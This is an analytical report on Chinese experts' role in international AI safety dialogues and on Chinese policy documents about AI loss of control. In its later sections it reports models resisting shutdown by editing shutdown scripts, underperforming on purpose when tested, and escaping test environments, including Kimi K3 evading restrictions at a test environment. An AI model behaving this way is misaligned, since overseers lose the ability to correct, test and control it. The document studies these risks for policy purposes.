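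Premier Li Qiang opened the conference and proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, tentatively to be based in Shanghai. The conference also issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals. The plan supports shared platforms for safety tests that countries would mutually recognise, a system for exchanging information about threats, and more spending on research into how models work. These measures overlap a good deal with what the dialogues had asked for. But the conference issued the plan in its own name, not the central government's, and the plan names no body to carry it out. Concordia AI also found that Li's main messages were very similar to the previous year's.

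### Concordia AI

Concordia AI is involved at almost every point in this history, usually in the background. Brian Tse, a former investment banker at J.P. Morgan, founded and runs it. GovAI's *Brian Tse* describes it as a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore, while the Bush China Foundation's *Brian Tse* calls it a startup. Neither term identifies a legal form, and these biographies don't give a founding year or name a funder. The missing funder is the most important omission because it makes the organisation's independence hard to judge from outside.

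Concordia AI's connections to the state are mostly advisory. Tse advises WAIC on AI governance, belongs to the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the industry ministry, and is an AI expert at the China Association for Science and Technology's think tank. These posts don't make Concordia AI a government body, but they do suggest that officials find it useful. An organisation that depends on such access probably has to be careful about what it criticises.

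Its foreign connections are just as close. Tse is a policy affiliate of GovAI, an AI governance research centre, and used to advise the Partnership on AI, an international non-profit. According to Oxford Martin AIGI's *Kwan Yee Ng*, Ng's duties at Concordia AI include its work with the United Nations, the AI safety summits and "Track II" dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts from different countries.

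Concordia AI does not organise IDAIS, and Tse first signed one of its statements in Shanghai in 2025. Concordia's role in the Singapore Consensus grew much faster between the two editions. Much of the larger Chinese role in the second edition consists of four people from this one small organisation (Tse, Ng, Oskar Galeev and Jonathan Lee), which is a reason for caution about reading it as a sign of state interest.

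At WAIC in 2025, Concordia AI hosted a forum on AI safety and governance and published reports on the state of AI safety in China and Singapore. It also co-hosted a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination with two Tsinghua institutes, two Oxford groups and the Carnegie Endowment.

Concordia AI's most substantial product that summer was the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, written with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It gives developers of general-purpose models a procedure for identifying, measuring and reducing severe risks. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research by AI, strategic deception, self-replication and collusion between systems. For each risk, it sets early-warning indicators and red lines beyond them.

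Most of these match the red lines from the 2024 Beijing dialogue, which had asked for a testable version. A companion report evaluated 18 Chinese and foreign models for signs of crossing the indicators. Developers are free to ignore the framework, but it is probably the clearest case of an idea from the joint statements leading to technical work inside China.

### Three explanations for the signatures

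The three main explanations for why these people sign are that they believe the danger is real, that they gain influence and standing, and that the state wants a voice in global rules and finds them useful.

If the scientists sign out of conviction, they should have raised their concerns before there was much to gain, and they should say the same things at home as abroad. Both are true of the core group. Some Chinese experts were worried by the late 2010s, years before any summit or safety institute. Yao went further than anyone needs to for an invitation to Oxford when he told WAIC in Shanghai in 2024 that people had found a way to create a far more powerful species, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

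If Chinese experts and institutions take part to gain standing, they should compete for official roles, publicise signatures and prefer texts that carry little risk for signatories. There is evidence for all three. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed to become the national institute, Tsinghua University publicises its experts' part in the dialogues, and many more Chinese experts have joined the Singapore process than have signed a call for a pause or a ban. The explanation works less well for the most prominent people, such as Yao, who already had a Turing Award and Xi's public praise and so had little standing to gain from another statement. It probably explains more about younger researchers and institutions than about the conveners.

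If the state's interests are the main cause, Chinese participation should be strongest where China wants to be represented, be framed in the government's language, and create few duties at home. CnAISDA fits this description very well. At the Paris launch, Xue presented the network as a way to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). In the WAIC speech that MIRI quotes, Li called for a global governance framework with broad consensus "as soon as possible". The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025) lists a new centre meant to contribute to such frameworks early on. But this explanation does not easily account for the signatures in 2023, when the first scientists signed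 without any such platform, or for demands such as international audits of national regulation, which were not government policy.

Singer and colleagues offer the best evidence on motives, drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and party documents. They conclude that the experts "appear genuinely concerned" about catastrophic risks, while the government probably backs CnAISDA mainly because it wants to take part in global governance. They call the experts policy entrepreneurs, people outside the formal chain of command who use expertise and contacts to turn an idea into government policy.

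Interviews have a weakness here, since people who want to be taken seriously abroad have every reason to sound sincere. The researchers are also fairly close to their subject. Carnegie co-hosted the 2025 workshop with Concordia AI, and Elmgren later contributed to the second Singapore Consensus. This probably made them better informed, but it could also have made them more generous in their judgments.

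Another way to check their conclusion is to compare what the same people put their names to in different roles. CnAISDA's launch document is surprisingly frank about the danger. It mentions systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks", and the Chinese version keeps the word for "existential", which the Venice statement had dropped. But it mostly calls for cooperation, investment and information sharing, and places no requirements on developers. Five months later Yao, Xue and Fu signed the Shanghai statement, which calls for compulsory safety evaluations.

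The worry is much the same in both texts, but the signatories ask for less when they speak for China. This is roughly what we would expect if the experts are sincere and the state sets limits on its own platform. However, a launch document would be more diplomatic than a scientists' appeal in any country, so the comparison supports the conclusion but doesn't prove it.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can accept all of this and still argue that the signatures have changed little. Elmgren and colleagues, the same three researchers, wrote in October 2025 that CnAISDA had taken "little substantive action" on global-scale risks and that safety remained secondary to growth. Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI had all joined the international safety commitments that companies first made in Seoul in 2024, but none had fulfilled them. Other companies' compliance was also patchy.

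Officials and scientists may also mean different things by safety. As late as July 2026, DigiChina's *Forum* found it unclear whether China's leaders worry in the way the international safety community does about alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend.

Elmgren and colleagues criticized DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, for being absent from the second round of the domestic commitments. A reader replied under the article that the "second round" was only a plan for future work, and that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they were carrying out the original promises. The reader seems to be right about the disclosures, but Concordia AI, which has no obvious reason to play them down, found them "relatively generic".

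A better reply is that the sceptics' evidence is mostly about the government and companies. The results have been a new forum, some serious testing at a state-backed laboratory, and few obligations for anyone, which is about what a sincere minority with good connections but no formal power would produce. Singer and colleagues themselves describe the CnAISDA group as holding a minority position in Chinese AI policy.

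In June 2025 they had called the upcoming WAIC an early test of the group's influence at home, asking how seriously top leaders would engage with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments would follow. The group got its own plenary and public confirmation of government support, but the commitments that followed were voluntary.

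## 2026: new statements and the Chinese government's own position

The safety commitments that Chinese companies made in 2025 were voluntary. In April 2026, the scientists at the fifth dialogue declared that voluntary commitments were not enough, at least for AI systems that can carry out serious cyberattacks. The Chinese government has not accepted this, although its documents now describe the danger in much the same terms as the scientists.

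### The London statement

The fifth IDAIS meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April. Participants forecast in their statement that, on current trends, "non-state actors with minimal capacity" will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full statement in English and Chinese.

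The signatories argue that some frontier systems can already do coding work in hours that would take expert teams weeks, and can find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. They warn that anyone with access to the right model could then shut down a hospital or a power grid, which used to take a state's resources. They think some damage is now likely, but that urgent action could still keep it from harming whole societies. They expect biological misuse to follow more slowly, and want mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders as an immediate priority.

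This forecast is unusually testable for an IDAIS statement because its one-year window ends in April 2027. But the signatories don't specify which state-level capabilities would count, so almost any serious attack by a lone hacker might seem to confirm it.

The Shanghai meeting nine months earlier had focused on AI systems that undermine their creators' control. The London statement mentions loss of control only once, near the end, as one of the later risks that cyberattacks should warn us about. This probably reflects the choice of topic for one meeting rather than a change of mind. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that on 30 April, less than two weeks later, Xue Lan spoke at a public event on existential risks from AI that Senator Bernie Sanders convened at the US Capitol. The problem also remained. In May, Concordia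 AI's *AI Safety in China* reported, in a headline about its monitoring of frontier models, that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated.

Misuse was not a new subject for the Chinese group either. Yao, Yi Zeng and Brian Tse also signed the *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. Misuse is also an easier subject for diplomacy, because China and the United States both already recognize the threat from hackers and terrorists and have agencies that fight them.

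The signatories say "the US and China in particular" have a special responsibility to coordinate. They want the leading AI countries to share information about AI-enabled cyber threats and to build their own capacity to evaluate dangerous capabilities.

Tsinghua University names two Chinese signatories, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who have now signed all five statements. Two names aren't enough to tell whether the Chinese group has grown or shrunk since 15 people from Chinese institutions signed in Shanghai.

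### The second Singapore Consensus

The 2026 Singapore Consensus came out of a meeting on 18 and 19 May and was published in July. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang were on its steering committee, and it covers loss of control prominently. This is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from the London agenda.

Bengio and colleagues write that AI behaviour that undermines human control is now a major practical problem for safety testing. A model that recognises a test can hide its abilities. Developers also increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, which makes it harder for people to check whether the oversight works. The 2026 edition therefore asks for research on tests that such models can't fool and on ways to verify automated oversight. It also adds a fourth research area, preparing society for accidents and misuse, because incidents over the past year showed that prevention alone isn't enough.

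The number of contributors from mainland Chinese institutions, not counting the committee and the writing team, barely changed between the two editions, but their employers did:

| Employer | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | 6 | 1 |
| Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei | 0 | 4, one from each |
| All mainland Chinese institutions | 13 | 14 |

The other nine contributors in 2026 include four from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two from CAICT, the think tank linked to the industry ministry. One of the CAICT contributors, Hu Naying, had signed the Shanghai statement.

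The companies may have come mainly for the companion report on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. It sets out ten principles for managing agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. Companies that sell agents have a commercial reason to help write such principles because, according to Bengio and colleagues, doubts about agents' reliability and security are a barrier to adoption. Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also contributed, so a Chinese company that stayed away would have left the principles to its competitors.

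Nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Z.ai, which make some of China's best-known open-weight models, is on the list. The Consensus treats the safety of such models as one of its most urgent topics, so these absences limit what we can infer from the new company names.

### How the state describes loss of control

TC260, a standards committee under the cyberspace regulator, has issued a new version of the government's AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times, describes the first two versions. The latest version is *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026).

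| Date | Text | Wording on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Framework 1.0 | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and then compete with humans for control |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | A sudden leap in intelligence could come first; "preventing loss of control" becomes part of a governance principle |
| July 2026 | Xi Jinping's speech at WAIC | China must keep improving measures to "forestall loss of control" |
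| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | AI already shows signs of improving itself, and people should watch whether it outruns their ability to predict and control it |

The biggest change is that Version 3.0 describes dangerous behavior that has reportedly already occurred, whereas in 2024 TC260 wrote about what future AI might do. According to a boxed passage, some models refused to shut down when users told them to, and altered or disabled the shutdown script so that they could continue. Others deliberately performed worse when they detected that they were being tested, and some broke out of test environments into real systems.

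In the preface, TC260 goes beyond particular incidents and describes AI as starting to speed up its own development by repeatedly improving itself. One of the principles that follow is to take prompt measures against risks to human survival and development. The document has limited force, however. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the 2025 version was not binding but might preview technical standards and possibly regulations.

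Much of this resembles what the scientists had signed earlier. Self-replication and power seeking were among the Beijing red lines six months before the first framework listed them. The boxed passage in version 3.0 makes almost the same point as the Shanghai statement of July 2025. TC260 warns that people can now launch complex cyberattacks by giving an AI system instructions in ordinary language. The London signatories had made that their main concern five months earlier.

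TC260's priorities differ from the scientists', however. It calls innovation and development the first priority and lists foreign export controls among the risks to AI's supply chain. It also proposes studying common rules for catastrophic risks, whereas the scientists had already proposed some.

### Did the scientists cause it?

Version 3.0's wording is closest to Xi's, although the order of events is suggestive. In the speech, as MIRI quotes it, Xi called for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" and for preventing abuse and malicious use. Version 3.0 has the same list in the same order, and ends the passage with Xi's demand that AI always remain under human control. Most of the list was already in the official summary of the Politburo's April 2025 study session. The simplest explanation is that the drafters copied the party leadership.

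TC260 attributes the examples of misbehaving models to industry reports. The scientists and the drafters could easily have read the same research.

Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two of the organisations that worked on the new version, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the regulator's centre for data and technology. It also mentions unnamed research institutes and companies, so some signatories or their colleagues may have been involved.

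In a 2025 Carnegie Endowment study, Singer and colleagues come closest to a causal claim. They argue that Chinese experts' presence at Bletchley Park and signatures on the extinction statement "legitimized AI safety as a potential policy priority", which is quite different from saying that the experts wrote the policy. By contrast, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* finds that many academic discussions "seem to have limited influence on actual policymaking".

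Both could be right, because scientists can make it safe for officials to discuss a danger and still have little say in what officials do about it. None of these sources traces any sentence in a Chinese policy document to a joint statement. After a year in which AI systems broke out of tests, officials might well have written most of version 3.0 even without the dialogues.

Chinese and foreign scientists had plenty of contact. In July, at the first WAIC that Xi attended, Xue and Zhou discussed open-weight models and self-improving AI with Bengio at a forum run by Concordia AI.

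### The conflict over open-weight models

The London signatories made a request about open-weight models that is awkward for the Chinese government. Anyone can download the parameters of these models, which are the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

The signatories want governments and developers to agree on thresholds of cyber capability through a "legal compact". Any model that crossed a threshold would need testing before release, and its developer might have to delay making it widely available. The signatories consider delays particularly important for open-weight models because nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. The Chinese translation published by Tsinghua AIR keeps both the compact and the call for delays, so readers in China saw the same demands.

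However, the government has officially encouraged open-source code for years. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* traces this policy to the 2021 five-year plan. Xi emphasised open source again at WAIC in July 2026, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026).

Beijing has good reasons for this. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* argues that free models have put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, and that people who build on it may think better of China. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* adds that these models spread Chinese technical standards in developing countries. Because American companies mostly keep their best models closed, a rule especially strict on open weights would hurt China more than the United States.

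The conflict is smaller than it first appears. The London signatories don't want to ban open-weight models and write that delays need not be permanent. According to Bengio and colleagues, these models are an estimated three to 12 months behind the frontier. Before an open model reaches a given threshold, defenders might therefore have months to repair the weaknesses that a closed model has already found.

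TC260 also accepts much of the scientists' diagnosis. It warns that people can remove or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms and that developers can't repair every copy. But it also criticizes closed models for having opaque rules and being hard for outsiders to audit.

Beijing has so far been permissive about open models in practice. Tech Policy Press concludes from the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not see such releases as an unacceptable risk. At WAIC, leaders of Chinese laboratories reported no government pressure to stop releasing their models openly. In August, Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times.

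China's approach to open-weight models may be starting to change. The Jamestown Foundation thinks Beijing may introduce "tiered governance" to balance the models' benefits against their risks. Concordia AI reported a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in September, which resembles what the London signatories wanted, but without the legal compact. In October, China introduced export controls on AI, which Concordia AI described as "not the end of open weight".

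This is the best evidence from 2026 on why people sign. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed a demand on open weights that conflicts with a policy the president personally promotes. If they had only wanted to please the government, they could have pressed for an equally serious-sounding statement that left out open weights. However, they didn't criticise Chinese policy by name, and the demand is one line in a long document.

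### Beijing's response to Amodei

In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that AI developers coordinate to slow frontier development. The essay also presented AI as a race between democratic and authoritarian governments, as Lim (2026) points out in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*. The Chinese government was unlikely to welcome that framing.

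Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun gave the official response on 14 September. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry dismissed the idea of a slowdown as "fearmongering". State media, which often go further than the diplomats, used the harsher phrase "Cold War playbook". Before meeting Xi later that month, Donald Trump, who also opposed a slowdown, wrote that China too wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", though this is his account of China's position and not a Chinese statement.

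TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework on the same day as Guo's rebuke. The Chinese government was thus warning that AI might escape human control while rejecting an American proposal to slow its development.

Lim thinks Beijing is willing to deal with the risks but wants an equal part in setting the standards. That explanation fits the timing well. It also fits China's launch at WAIC of the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose 29 founding members include no major Western democracy. A less flattering explanation is that a country that is behind in AI has little reason to accept a slowdown proposed by a company that is ahead.

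Lee reports that, according to the White House, the two governments agreed at the summit to a dialogue on "Super Intelligence" and a channel for communicating about incidents, but neither agreed to slow down. The channel is fairly close to the information sharing the London signatories had asked for. The rejection of Amodei's proposal doesn't put Beijing in direct conflict with the signatories, because none of the five IDAIS statements asks for a general slowdown.

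### The Chinese members of the UN panel

The two Chinese members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI are Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud computing business, and Song Haitao, who heads the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute. Neither is among the main IDAIS signatories.

The General Assembly set out the selection procedure in the August 2025 resolution that created the panel. Candidates answered an open call, the Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them. The Secretary-General had to consider government nominations and could recommend no more than two people of any nationality. Members serve in a personal capacity.

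This makes their selection harder to interpret than Zeng's place on the Expert Advisory Panel of the International AI Safety Report, for which the Chinese government chose its own nominee. Song and Wang may have had Beijing's support, but their appointment doesn't prove it, or show that Beijing or the UN wanted to keep the IDAIS signatories out. Some signatories may not have applied, and with only two places for China, most would have missed out anyway. According to FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, Zeng had already served on an earlier UN advisory body on AI, so signing the statements evidently didn't rule out a UN role. Song and Wang's appointment mostly shows that the pool of Chinese experts with international standing extends beyond the signatories.
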